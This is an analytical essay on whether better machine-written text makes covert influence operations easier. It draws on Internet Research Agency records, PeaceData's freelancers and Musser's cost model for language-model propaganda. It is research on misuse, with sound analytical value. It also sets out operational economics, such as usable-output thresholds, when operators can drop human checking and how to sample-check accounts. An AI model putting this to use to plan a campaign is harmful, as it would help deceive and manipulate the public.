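# Why the quality of machine-written text matters for misuse: language models and the cost of influence operations

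## What is the argument that better machine writing makes misuse easier?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a target audience believes or does, usually run by people who hide their involvement. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any covert or deceptive attempt to influence opinion, whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it. The best-known example is the work of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. In 2016 they used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside the same Islamic centre in Houston. Governments run such operations against foreigners and their own citizens, and some marketing firms run them for hire. Some operations try to persuade people, while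 others try to rouse those who already agree or post so much material that people overlook an awkward story.

All of this takes a lot of writing, and until a few years ago people had to do it. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and can then write new text, which researchers call synthetic text, in response to instructions. After these systems began to produce passable paragraphs, around 2019, an argument about misuse emerged. It is roughly that convincing writers are hard to find and cost money, which has kept covert propaganda, fraud and spam smaller and clumsier than they would otherwise be. A machine that writes convincingly would remove that limit, and the better it writes, the more completely it would do so.

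Researchers still rely on the argument. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how far 17 current models will help to spread state-backed claims, assumes that the cost and slowness of manual writing used to limit influence operations. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-enabled campaigns, describes human operators as plausible but "expensive, slow, and difficult to scale". Both papers mention this only as background.

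### Where an operation needs text

*AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, a paper from CSET (a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University), divides a campaign into stages. Operators first study the audience they want to manipulate, which is mostly reading. They then assemble infrastructure: social media accounts, groups, websites, and personas (the invented citizens or journalists under whose names the operation will publish). Each persona requires some writing, because it needs a biography and a believable history of posts. It also needs an account, which requires an email address or phone number that better writing can't supply.

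Operators do most of their writing at the content stage. They produce short posts and comments that imitate ordinary people, long articles for fake news sites, and images and video. At the distribution stage, they post the material and amplify it with automated accounts and, where they can, the platform's ranking algorithm. Text matters here mainly because it has to vary, since a thousand accounts posting the same sentence are easy to spot. Many operations also argue with real users, which CSET likens to hand-to-hand combat. This requires writing on demand in the middle of someone else's conversation. The last stage is the effect on the audience, which operators control least.

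Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, divide the process differently, into ten links that start well before any writing, with the acquisition of internet addresses and accounts. They note that not every operation goes through every phase. They also define engagement as any attempt to interact with outsiders, successful or not. This definition includes the efforts of Spamouflage, a Chinese network that sometimes posted under common hashtags to attract attention but typically got no response from anyone outside the network.

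It is hard to observe whether an operation changes minds, so investigators often grade it by how far its material spreads. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo sorts operations into six categories. Category One operations stay in one community on one platform. Category Two operations spread to either several platforms or several communities, and Category Three operations spread to both. Category Four operations reach mainstream media, Category Five operations are amplified by celebrities or politicians, and Category Six operations trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or include a call for violence. The scale does not measure whether people believe the material. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that it is also better suited to operations that seek virality than to those that quietly build relationships.

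### The argument in the GPT-3 paper

The standard statement of the argument comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues write that language models could augment any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text, such as misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and the cover stories that con artists use to win a victim's trust. Many of these activities, they write, "bottleneck on human beings to write sufficiently high quality text", so a model that writes well could make them easier to carry out and more effective. They conclude that the potential for misuse grows with text quality, and they call it a concerning milestone that people had trouble telling GPT-3's short news articles from human ones.

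The whole passage is two paragraphs long. It is hedged with "many" and "could", and it gives no evidence that writers were in fact scarce. The authors say they dwell on harms to stimulate research, not because they believe the harms outweigh the benefits. That is fair enough for a paper mostly about something else, but the conclusion needs more than the two paragraphs supply. For better machine writing to bring more, or more damaging, influence operations, five things have to hold:

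1. Skilled writers are scarce or expensive enough that operators run fewer or poorer operations for want of them.
2. A language model can do those writers' work, even after counting the time people spend instructing it and checking what comes out.
3. Readers, and the investigators who hunt for fakes, cannot tell the result from human writing.
4. Better text changes more minds, or moves more people to act, than the text operators already had.
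5. Nothing else keeps the operation at its present size once text is plentiful.

Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true, and different conclusions depend on different claims. Operations get cheaper if models can replace paid writers and the text passes as human. That could be true even if writers were never scarce, since a state agency that employs many of them would still save on wages. Each message becomes more effective only if better text is more persuasive. The total amount of harm rises by much only if nothing else limits operations once text is easy to produce.

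The bottleneck metaphor makes that last condition easy to miss. Widening a bottleneck raises output only until the next narrowest point limits it. Suppose an operation's staff can write 200 posts a day, and its accounts can carry 300 a day before the platform removes them. A model that writes 10,000 posts a day would increase the supply of text fiftyfold but raise output by only 50 per cent, from 200 posts to 300.

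Goldstein and colleagues broadly accept the argument, but their analysis suggests that better writing removes only part of what limits influence operations. They say existing operations are limited by resources, the quality of the message, and the risk of detection. Writing affects all three, but so do other things. Money pays for accounts as well as writers, and messages persuade less when they contradict what the reader already thinks, as well as when they are badly reasoned. They also list what a propagandist needs to use a language model successfully: a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience open to influence. Better writing doesn't help with distribution, and it helps with the audience only if it is in fact more persuasive.

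Whether skilled writers were scarce also depends on the operation's purpose. Goldstein and colleagues observe that the quality of each message matters far less if operators want only to distract. Flooding a hashtag, for example, requires many messages. But an operator who poses as a journalist and pitches articles to real editors has to write like a journalist, and the GPT-3 paper's word "sufficiently" begins to matter in such cases.

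### What "text quality" covers

The argument is hard to judge partly because text quality covers several abilities, which models acquired at different times and which help at different stages of an influence operation.

| Component | What it means | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammatical sentences that make sense together | All written content |
| Idiom | The slang, references and habits of the group a persona claims to belong to | Personas; short posts |
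| Variety | Many differently worded versions of one message | Distribution through many accounts |
| Length | Staying coherent over a whole article | Fake news sites and fake journalists |
| Steerability | Keeping to the claim, slant and tone the operator asked for | Content; messages for particular groups |
| Reliability | Few bad outputs among the good ones | Every stage, by cutting the need for checking |
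| Conversation | Replies that follow another person's over many turns | Arguing with real users |

Fluency was the first and most visible improvement in machine-written text. Goldstein and colleagues print two completions of the phrase "The meaning of life is". A 2011 model continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and then became nonsensical, while GPT-3, in 2020, produced a bland but grammatical reflection on the universe. But fluency alone does not make a persona convincing. Investigators have caught fake accounts through a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, and even a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. A model with a good command of the target language removes such slips, so idiom may be worth more than fluency to an operator working abroad. However, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that coverage of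 African languages is still patchy, and that the resulting factual and cultural errors can make synthetic personas easier to identify.

Networks of automated accounts used to be easy to find because they repeated identical wording, which researchers nicknamed "copypasta". Even GPT-3 could vary the wording. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* tested it on six writing tasks common in disinformation campaigns and found that it excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme with little human involvement. It also did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to a chosen slant, though that part of the study was small. CSET found that a person working with GPT-3 could produce credible messages aimed at particular groups within minutes. It concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in an operation but would help them write moderate- to high-quality messages at a much greater scale.

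Long articles were harder for both people and machines to write. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, published articles under the names of invented journalists through a front called the Inside Syria Media Center. The front was exposed after its operators copied text from one invented journalist's articles into another's and an editor who had received a submission started asking questions. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, and some of the freelancers looked into their employer and exposed it. Goldstein and colleagues use these cases to argue that a model able to write long text would let operators avoid such risky shortcuts. GPT-3 could only partly do this. Brown and colleagues admit that its longer samples sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence or contradicted what came before.

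Language models now follow instructions, but early ones only continued the text they received, which made them hard to steer. Given "What is 15 times 37?", an early model might respond with another multiplication question, because a list of exam questions is as plausible a continuation as the answer. A propagandist who wanted a particular claim in a particular voice would need a good deal of practice to get much use from such a model.

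How much labour a model saves depends on how reliable it is. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues imagine a social media bot that is coherent 99% of the time and incoherent 1% of the time. The bot spares its operator a great deal of writing, but nobody knows in advance which outputs are incoherent, so a person still has to read a thousand posts to catch about ten bad ones. The scale of the operation is then limited by how fast people can read, which is a looser limit than how fast they can write. That limit disappears only when the operator trusts the model enough to stop checking or does not mind occasional gibberish, which may well be true of an operation that only wants to cause confusion around a topic.

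Conversation came last. In 2022 Goldstein and colleagues still listed "little interactivity or long-range dialogue" among the limits of current models.

### From GPT-2 to the 2023 forecasts

OpenAI acted on the argument before anyone had much evidence for it. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* and declined to release the full model. It feared that people would use the system to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or faked social media posts. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on obscure ones. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, then released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI staged the release to leave time between versions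 to study their effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that this approach sparked debate among researchers, though some still recommend it.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The same post says more than five groups had already replicated GPT-2, which limited what withholding it could achieve. By November, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, readers scored the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the next size up at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. By the same argument that links quality to misuse,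 risk should barely rise if quality barely rises. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but expected misuse to become more likely if outputs became more reliable and coherent.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, also examined actual misuse, grouping potential misusers by skill. For low- and mid-skilled actors, the researchers monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They had found plenty of talk about misusing language models after GPT-2 came out in spring 2019, much of it tracking media coverage, but fewer experiments since then and no successful deployments. Well-resourced groups, often working for states, do not discuss their plans in public, so the researchers consulted professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no discernible change in operations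 since GPT-2. They doubted that language models were worth a large investment, because nobody had shown them to be significantly better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling what the models wrote were still at an early stage.

This evidence is thin, and it fits two explanations. Brown and colleagues thought the models were not yet reliable or steerable enough, and would interest malicious actors more once they were. Another possibility is that well-funded groups saw no advantage over existing methods because human writers were already good enough. If so, a shortage of writers was never the main problem, at least for states.

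Researchers disagreed about this risk at a workshop in October 2020. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, report that one participant was sceptical because photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and had left the public more alert to fakes. Another argument in the discussion was that human labour might remain more cost-effective. Others thought it obvious that automation would be much cheaper than training and paying people. The participants agreed that somebody should study the economics.

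The most complete early forecast is a 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues, which grew out of a two-day workshop in October 2021 with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning. Goldstein and colleagues sort the likely changes into actors, behaviour and content, a scheme that the disinformation researcher Camille François introduced. Lower costs would draw in more propagandists of more kinds and would favour firms that run influence campaigns for hire. Campaigns would grow, expensive tactics such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others would get cheaper, and new tactics such as one-on-one chatbots would appear. Messages would become more credible and persuasive, especially where the propagandist knew the target's language or culture poorly. Operations would also be harder to discover because they would no longer need copied text.

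The authors had high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but they said it was unclear exactly how the models would be used and described many of their scenarios as possibilities, not inevitabilities. Some of their evidence was suggestive at best. One researcher had trained a freely available model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. This shows that one person can publish a great deal, but not whether the messages influenced anybody. Investigators have since documented language models in real operations at scale, as *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) notes, but that does not establish what the operators gained from using them.

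Goldstein and colleagues also suggested that the link between quality and misuse could weaken. Models in 2022 were already close to automating a convincing tweet. If most operations work by sending many short messages to people who have little attention to give them, a propagandist has few reasons to invest in a model that can write pages of human-like text.

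## Were skilled writers really what held influence operations back?

The argument's first claim is that before language models, operators ran fewer or poorer operations because good writers were scarce or expensive. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg is the best test case because hackers leaked some of its papers, former employees talked to reporters, and American investigators obtained its budgets.

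### Staff, pay and quotas in St Petersburg

The earliest detailed account is BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America*, which appeared in June 2014 and drew on hacked emails. By then the agency was about a year old, employed over 600 people and was on course to spend more than $10 million that year. In April it had started a project with 25 employees to comment on American websites. The project's supposed leader said he had never worked there and called the leak a provocation, though nobody had shown any of the hackers' earlier leaks to be false.

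Later headcounts differ. Global Voices (2015) reported over 400 staff, while the Russian magazine RBC later put the figure at more than 250, according to Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017). The counts may differ partly because the agency was one of a dozen companies in a larger effort known as Project Lakhta. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Holt (2018) puts the whole project's spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017, only some of which went on the United States. The desk that wrote for Americans had more than 80 employees in July 2016, according to the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, and RBC's sources said it had as many as 90 at its peak.

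The job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 in BuzzFeed News' *Here Are Some Job Ads For The Russian Troll Factory* offered content staff, who did the basic job, about 40,000 rubles a month, while a web programmer could get 60,000. Vitaly Bespalov, an aspiring journalist who joined in 2015, told Time that he earned 45,000 rubles, then about $700 and well above starting pay in his field. One former employee of the agency told the broadcaster RFE/RL that his quota was 135 comments per 12-hour shift, and another described up to 120 comments in 11 hours, which is about 11 an hour in both cases.

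The agency seems to have paid above the going rate to get people who would put up with the work, rather than because writers were hard to find. Bespalov remembered an advertisement with "no requirements", and an anonymous former employee in Euromaidan Press' *How Russian trolls are recruited, trained and deployed* thought the agency would take anyone who could write and speak Russian. Applicants did take a short writing test, and one who told his story to The Moscow Times (2017) had to write a comment about "fascist elements" in the United States. He had debts, felt a little ashamed, and says he stayed only for the money. The programmer's higher wage also suggests that writing was not the skill the agency found hardest to hire.

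### What a post cost

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) bases its wage and output figures on reports like these. Musser needed a price for human writing before he could estimate what a language model saves. He estimated that writers earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produce 5 to 25 posts an hour. The ranges are wide partly because they cover different organisations and years.

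The $9.53 comes from the advertisements offering 40,000 rubles a month. Musser converted the salary at the best exchange rate of 2014 and 2015, assumed 160 hours of work a month, and adjusted the result to 2022 prices. The same salary at the worst exchange rate, over 240 hours, comes to $2.86. Most of that gap is due to the collapse of the ruble in late 2014 rather than differences between writers. As a check, he took the half of the agency's $10 million budget that the leaked papers set aside for cash payments, divided it among 600 employees, and got $3.62 to $5.44 an hour. The $1.41 comes from a different organisation, Cyber Front Z, which appears to have some link to the agency. A reporter for the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* applied for a job there in 2022 and received an offer worth $1.41 to $2.78 an hour.

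The high end of the output range also comes from Cyber Front Z, which expected 200 comments a shift. The low end of about five an hour comes from the agency's 2014 instructions to tweet 50 times a day. That is probably too low, because the same instructions, according to BuzzFeed, also called for 50 comments a day on news articles, plus posts from six Facebook accounts. If one person did all of this, as the instructions seem to require, the rate was at least 10 an hour, close to what RFE/RL's interviewees described.

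Musser's average is 44 cents a post, with a range of 6 cents to $1.91. Correcting the output figure would roughly halve the upper end. Bespalov's $700 a month and quota of 135 comments a shift work out to between 26 and 39 cents a comment, using Musser's assumptions about working hours. These numbers are rough, but both estimates put the cost of a routine comment well under a dollar. At 44 cents each, $1 million buys about 2.3 million posts.

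### The trouble with English

Most of those comments were in Russian, and the agency's early English was bad. Klishin (2014), who saw some of the hacked material, reported "serious grammatical errors" in the screenshots. BuzzFeed judged most of the comments "barely coherent", although the agency had tried to hire English teachers for its staff.

If people who could write for Americans were scarce, the agency should have paid more for them. It did, but reports differ on how much. Meduza's summary of the RBC investigation puts pay on the American desk at 80,000 to 120,000 rubles a month, two to three times the advertised rate for content staff. Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation* (2017), drawing on the same investigation, says the lowest-paid employees got 55,000 plus bonuses that depended on how readers reacted. Alan Baskayev, who described the agency's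 American work on Russian television, said he earned 50,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Former Russian Troll Describes Night Shift as 'Bacchanalia'* (2017). RBC put the desk's salaries at about $1 million a year. Ninety people would cost almost exactly that at 55,000 rubles each, and about $1.5 million at 80,000. This favours the lower figure, but not decisively, because the desk had 90 people only at its peak. The premium for English may have been about a quarter, which is too small to suggest that such writers were rare.

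The agency could also find more people when it wanted them. According to Mother Jones, the American desk tripled in size within about a year. RBC reported that its material reached 30 million people a week in 2016. The desk spent about $80,000 over two years on roughly 100 American activists. It recruited them online in English, and they staged some 40 rallies without knowing who was paying. The English may have improved by then, and reaching people doesn't mean changing their minds, but a shortage of fluent writers didn't keep this operation small.

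The agency also had a problem with American readers that perfect English would not have done much to solve. A report on comment sections, included in the 2014 papers, found that readers reacted "extremely negatively" to pro-Russian comments and assumed that the writers were ideologues or were being paid. A former member of the foreign desk later explained, in an interview that MEMRI translated, that staff could not mention Russia or Putin and had to know the main American disputes, such as taxes and guns. After this change of subject, writers needed to understand what Americans argued about, which is a different skill from writing correct sentences and perhaps harder to teach in St Petersburg.

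### Copying and hiring outsiders

An operator without enough good writers can copy text or pay somebody else to write it. Copying saves labour, and text taken from a native speaker contains none of the errors a foreign writer might make. In October 2019 Facebook removed 50 Instagram accounts with links to the Internet Research Agency. The network-analysis company Graphika nicknamed the campaign "IRACopyPasta". The operators had taken most of their content from real users, and some posts were memes with no accompanying text. But *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* (Graphika, 2019) also found several accounts sharing the same content within hours or days of each other, which reinforced the impression that they belonged to one network.

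Other operators reused their own text. *The Techniques* records that Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that ran for six years, posted one article about Sweden on Medium, a BuzzFeed forum, a British student site and elsewhere on a single day in June 2018. Reposting meant the operation had less to write, but it didn't make the writing better. In 2017, the operation had used throwaway accounts to spread a story about Emmanuel Macron in what *Highlights* calls "unidiomatic English".

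Copied text is weak evidence of a shortage of skilled writers, because anyone who has to fill a thousand accounts will paste if there is no penalty for it, however many good writers they employ. Copying also makes the price of an original post harder to estimate. Musser points out that his figure of 44 cents per post is an average over everything a worker produced, including pasted material, so an original post must have cost more.

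Paying outsiders to write is better evidence, because it costs money and brings strangers into the operation. Operators linked to the agency employed activists in Ghana to write posts for a network exposed in March 2020. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues place this in a series of operations, beginning with the copied Instagram posts, in which agency-linked operators avoided writing their own content. They think the practice reduced the risk of basic language errors giving an operation away. Besides good English, the activists may have offered a feel for the causes they wrote about.

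### PeaceData's freelancers

The third operation in that run was PeaceData, which posed as a left-wing news site. It first republished other outlets' articles, then began to carry original English work in March 2020. By the end of August it had published over 500 articles in English and over 200 in Arabic. Invented editors with computer-generated faces recruited the writers through social media and freelance job sites. Wanless and Walters (2020), in *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine*, count more than twenty journalists, Walters among them, and report offers of up to $250 an article. In August the site advertised for at least ten "freelancers with the lowest rates", offering $75.

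Jack Delaney, a Brooklyn writer who had lost his restaurant job in the pandemic, gives his account in CounterPunch's *It's Time To Nationalize Social Media And Big Tech* (2020). An editor called Alex Lacusta offered him $200 to $250 a piece, then cut the rate to $100 to $150 and suggested he might get a regular column. Delaney looked up the editors and other contributors, liked what he found and accepted. He noticed that Lacusta dropped prepositions and confused singular and plural, but busy editors at real publications had made mistakes too. He wrote three articles at $100 each, according to CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped* (2020).

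Walters wrote a 1,000-word article on Chinese political influence in New Zealand. It mentioned Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, and PeaceData paid for it promptly, according to DispatchLive's *Duped by Russia, freelance writers ensnared in disinformation campaign* (2020). A journalist who wrote about Turkey and Julian Assange had less freedom, complaining in The Business Standard's *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* that the editors kept asking for more political spin.

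PeaceData, which came six years after the leaked comments, is good evidence that the operators could not write native English themselves. When they edited a borrowed article, they gave it a headline that misspelled "reduce" as "reduse". Lacusta's Facebook posts mostly quoted the articles they linked to, and Nimmo and colleagues suggest this may have been to leave less room for mistakes.

But it is equally good evidence that writing by native English speakers was cheap. If PeaceData had commissioned all 500 English articles at its top rate of $250, it would have paid $125,000, about one per cent of what Project Lakhta spent in 2017. It actually paid less, since many of the articles were copies. Out-of-work writers were also easy to find in 2020.

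Wanless and Walters also doubt that the operators were paying mainly for prose. They describe the writers as "the camouflage". The fake editors asked contributors to write about their own countries, share the articles with their own followers, and press any mainstream outlets they knew to republish them. Lacusta pitched all three of Delaney's pieces to the magazine *CounterPunch*, which did not run them. Anyone who checked Delaney's byline would have found a real person with a record of published work, which a language model could not have supplied even though it could have written the articles.

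The good writing did not attract many readers either. PeaceData's English Facebook page had 198 likes when Facebook removed it. Of 323 articles with sharing data, 96 per cent had fewer than 100 shares, and two-thirds had fewer than ten. The page was only about three months old, so this is not a fair test of what it might have become. Still, competent articles by native speakers reached very few people, whereas the agency's own staff had reached millions in 2016, when they had a much larger network that the platforms had not yet suspended.

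Outside writers can also expose an operation, and Nimmo and colleagues note that the freelancers became a pool of witnesses. But in PeaceData's case the FBI tipped off Facebook, and the freelancers whose accounts have been published learned whom they had been working for only when the takedown became news.

### Volume, distraction and the cost of accounts

Some governments have little need for good prose in their influence operations. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts*, estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year to distract people rather than argue with them. Musser reports that between October 2018 and December 2021, only three countries' covert networks posted more than 10 million tweets that Twitter later identified and removed. People working for the Chinese government were writing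 far more comments than that by hand every year.

People call these writers the "50 cent army", on the assumption that they earn about half a dollar a post. King, Pan and Roberts question that and attribute much of the posting to ordinary government officials. Musser describes the officials as salaried in one passage and as paid by the post in another. The difference matters for cost because an extra comment from a salaried official adds nothing to the wage bill, though it takes up working time. Either way, a shortage of skilled writers was not holding the operation back.

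The Russian records do not support a separate objection, that text was never the expensive part. Musser allows that for some operations writing may cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels, but he gives no figures. RBC estimates that the American desk spent about $1 million a year on salaries and $200,000 on advertisements and local activists. Holt lists some of Project Lakhta's other costs for the first half of 2018, when its proposed budget was over $10 million: over $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram advertisements, and $18,000 for "bloggers" and "developing accounts" on Twitter.

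Labour was by far the largest expense on the American desk, but not all of that labour was writing. Under the 2014 plan, each employee ran ten Twitter accounts and six Facebook accounts and had to win 500 subscribers in the first month. The same people wrote the posts and maintained the accounts, often in the same hour, so the wage bill doesn't show how much was spent on each. Finding out how much of that labour remains once a model does the writing requires looking at operations that have since adopted AI.

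### Which kinds of writing were scarce

A shortage of skilled writers did not hold back operations that posted short comments in the operator's own language. The agency hired almost anyone literate, and China used officials it already had. Cheaper text would save such operators some money, but they could already post about as much as they wanted.

The strongest evidence that a lack of skilled writers held influence operations back comes from foreign-language work. Operators paid extra, tried to hire English teachers, copied from native speakers and finally brought in outsiders, but after six years they still made elementary mistakes. They could easily produce bad English in bulk but struggled to produce good English. The shortage of skilled writers made operations easier to spot and probably less convincing, but there is little sign that it made them smaller.

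Long articles are a mixed case because writers were plentiful at $100 apiece, but few people wrote like native speakers, knew who they were working for and kept quiet about it. Operators therefore had to choose between staff who wrote clumsily and strangers who might talk. A model that writes well removes the need to choose, which may be worth more to an operator than the fee it saves.

Sustained conversation was probably the tightest limit, though the evidence is thin. An operator can't carry on an argument by pasting in prepared text, and can follow only a few arguments at a time. The agency's 2014 instructions may reflect this, since they required 50 comments and 50 tweets a day but a minimum of only two discussions in Facebook groups. Polished writing seems to have mattered less than time. Lacusta recruited Delaney despite his faulty grammar, and the American desk persuaded 100 activists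 to work for it.

These cases are all operations that went ahead, run by states or by operators with a rich patron. A small group that gave up on the idea because none of its members could write passable English would have left no leaked budget and no former employees to interview. If a lack of writers did prevent some operations, they were most likely ones planned by small groups like this, and the records from St Petersburg can't be used to count them.

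## How much does a language model save a propagandist?

A routine comment from the St Petersburg agency cost well under a dollar, so it isn't obvious that a machine could save its managers much. Sceptics have argued that human writing is already cheap and that somebody still has to sort through the machine's output. Tamkin and colleagues had reported a call for research on the economics, and Musser answered it in 2023. His dollar figures are rough, but the algebra behind them is simple and more reliable.

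### From a handwritten post to a checked one

Let w be a writer's hourly wage and L the number of posts the writer produces in an hour. A human-written post then costs w/L.

If a language model writes a post and nobody reads it before it goes out, the only cost per post is running the model, which Musser calls IC, for inference cost. He estimated this at about one cent in 2023, compared with an average of 44 cents for a post written by a human. Full automation is therefore always cheaper per post, and an operator recovers each dollar of fixed setup cost after about 2.3 posts.

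Musser doubted that many operators would work this way with the models of 2023, because most of them care whether their posts make sense. He assumed instead that a person would check each output, perhaps edit it lightly, and then post it or throw it away. This adds two quantities. The review speed-up, α, is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and check an output than write a post from scratch. A checker gets through αL outputs an hour, so each one costs w/(αL) in wages, plus IC. The usable-output rate, p, is the share of outputs worth posting. If p is one in four, the checker has to go through four outputs on average to find one, so the cost of each output must be divided by p:

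cost of a checked post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

The language model saves money when this is less than w/L. Rearranged, the condition is

p > 1/α + IC × L/w

The last term is usually small, so as a rule of thumb α must exceed 1/p. Goldstein and colleagues give the same rule in a simpler form. If one output in five is usable, the model saves money as long as a person can read at least five posts in the time it takes to write one.

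Suppose a writer earns $4 an hour, writes 10 posts an hour, and can check a model's outputs five times as fast. If the model costs a tenth of a cent per output, each checked output costs 8.1 cents, of which 8 cents is wages.

| How the operator produces posts | Cost per usable post | Posts for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes them | $0.40 | 2.5 million |
| A person checks them, p = 0.2 | $0.405 | 2.5 million |
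| A person checks them, p = 0.75 | $0.108 | 9.3 million |
| A person checks them, p = 1 | $0.081 | 12.3 million |
| Nobody checks them, p = 1 | $0.001 | 1 billion |

When only a fifth of a language model's outputs are usable, the person checking them spends as long rejecting bad posts as a writer would spend writing good ones, so the model saves nothing. When three-quarters are usable, the model cuts the cost by 73 per cent. If every output were usable, the saving would rise only to about 80 per cent, because a person would still be reading every post.

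### Musser's estimates

Musser did not know the true value of any of these quantities, so he gave each a range and drew 10,000 random combinations. For wages and output, he used the wide ranges he had taken from reports about Russian operations. For the running cost, he assumed a post of about 40 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI and its competitor Cohere would have charged between $0.0006 and $0.0024 for a post of that length. He raised the top of the range tenfold, to $0.024, to allow for operators who run a model on their own equipment.

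The speed-up, α, was the hardest to estimate. Musser settled on a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers, which were the best evidence he could find. Both ends of the range correspond roughly to the same experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task about 2.3 times as fast. The experiment did not record how much of what the assistant suggested they used. If they used all of it, α was 2.3. If they used only about a quarter, as programmers did in other studies, they must have dealt with each suggestion much faster, and α was between 9 and 10.5.

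On average, a language model begins to save money when about 25 per cent of its outputs are usable, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51 per cent. Almost all of that spread comes from α. Over the range of α from 2 to 10, 1/α averages 0.20, and the cost of running the model adds about 0.04, which together give roughly the 25 per cent average.

Musser estimates that at p = 0.75 a propagandist would save over 67 per cent of the cost of writing, or about $3 million over 10 million posts. The interval is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because wages and output are so uncertain.

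Even a mediocre model can therefore save most of the cost of writing, although sceptics thought human checking would cancel out the gain. But $3 million is not much for a state. Musser counts about 5 million tweets from Russian covert networks in Twitter's published data, which cover a little over three years. On his averages, a model would have saved the operators about $1.5 million on those tweets, or roughly $500,000 a year, while Project Lakhta as a whole was spending about $12 million a year. The Twitter data have gaps and leave out every other platform, so the real saving would have been larger, though probably not large enough to change what the Russian government could afford.

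A small group has more to gain, mainly in time. Under the assumptions in the table, writing 10,000 posts by hand takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Checking enough model outputs to get 10,000 usable ones at p = 0.75 takes 267 hours, or just under seven weeks. Volunteers who would never have paid anybody $4,000 save no money, but they might now attempt a campaign they would otherwise have given up on.

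### When nobody checks

If a person checks every post, and checking is α times as fast as writing, the saving can't exceed 1 − 1/α, however good the language model becomes. The limit is 80 per cent when α is 5 and 90 per cent when α is 10. Better writing moves p towards 1, and once p is close to 1, the checker's wages are nearly the whole cost.

The value of dropping the checker depends on what the operator wants. In the table, an operator who needs a fixed number of posts gets most of the benefit from a fairly unreliable model, which cuts the cost per post from 40 cents to 11. Dropping the checker saves at most another 11 cents. For an operator who wants to publish as much as possible, the checker is the main obstacle. Checking ten million posts would take 200,000 hours even if every post were usable, or about a year's work for 100 people. Without checking, the same output needs almost no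 staff, and the cost per post falls by a factor of 81.

The GPT-3 paper's bot is reliable 99 per cent of the time but still needed a human. In the worked example, a checker earns $8 for reading 100 of its posts in two hours and finds one bad post, so checking is worthwhile only if a bad post would do at least $8 worth of damage to the operation. At 99.9 per cent reliability, finding each bad post costs $80, while at 75 per cent it costs only 32 cents. No single level of reliability therefore makes the human unnecessary, because the damage a bad post does depends on the account. A garbled reply from one of a thousand throwaway accounts would do the operation almost no damage, but the same reply from an invented journalist with a year of published articles could expose the whole persona.

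Some operators seem to have stopped checking the model's output very early. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message in the spring of 2023. Anyone who read these posts before they went out would presumably have deleted them.

Operators can also check only a sample of the posts, or only those from their most valuable accounts. Musser points out that they can trade α against p by spending longer on the instructions and on editing, which makes more of the outputs usable but slows the work down. Goldstein and colleagues add that an unreliable model calls for more skilled operators, who may themselves be scarce. In that case, a propagandist who uses a model to make up for a lack of writers may still lack people who know how to use it.

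### Prices and reliability in late 2026

The best language models cost only about a third less per token than in 2023. OpenAI's price list for developers, *Flagship models*, gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same price for that company's leading public model. A 40-token post therefore costs $0.0016, compared with $0.0024 from GPT-4 when Musser was writing. One reason is that developers have used much of the gain in efficiency to make models better. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the recent progress on difficult tests has depended on using more expensive models.

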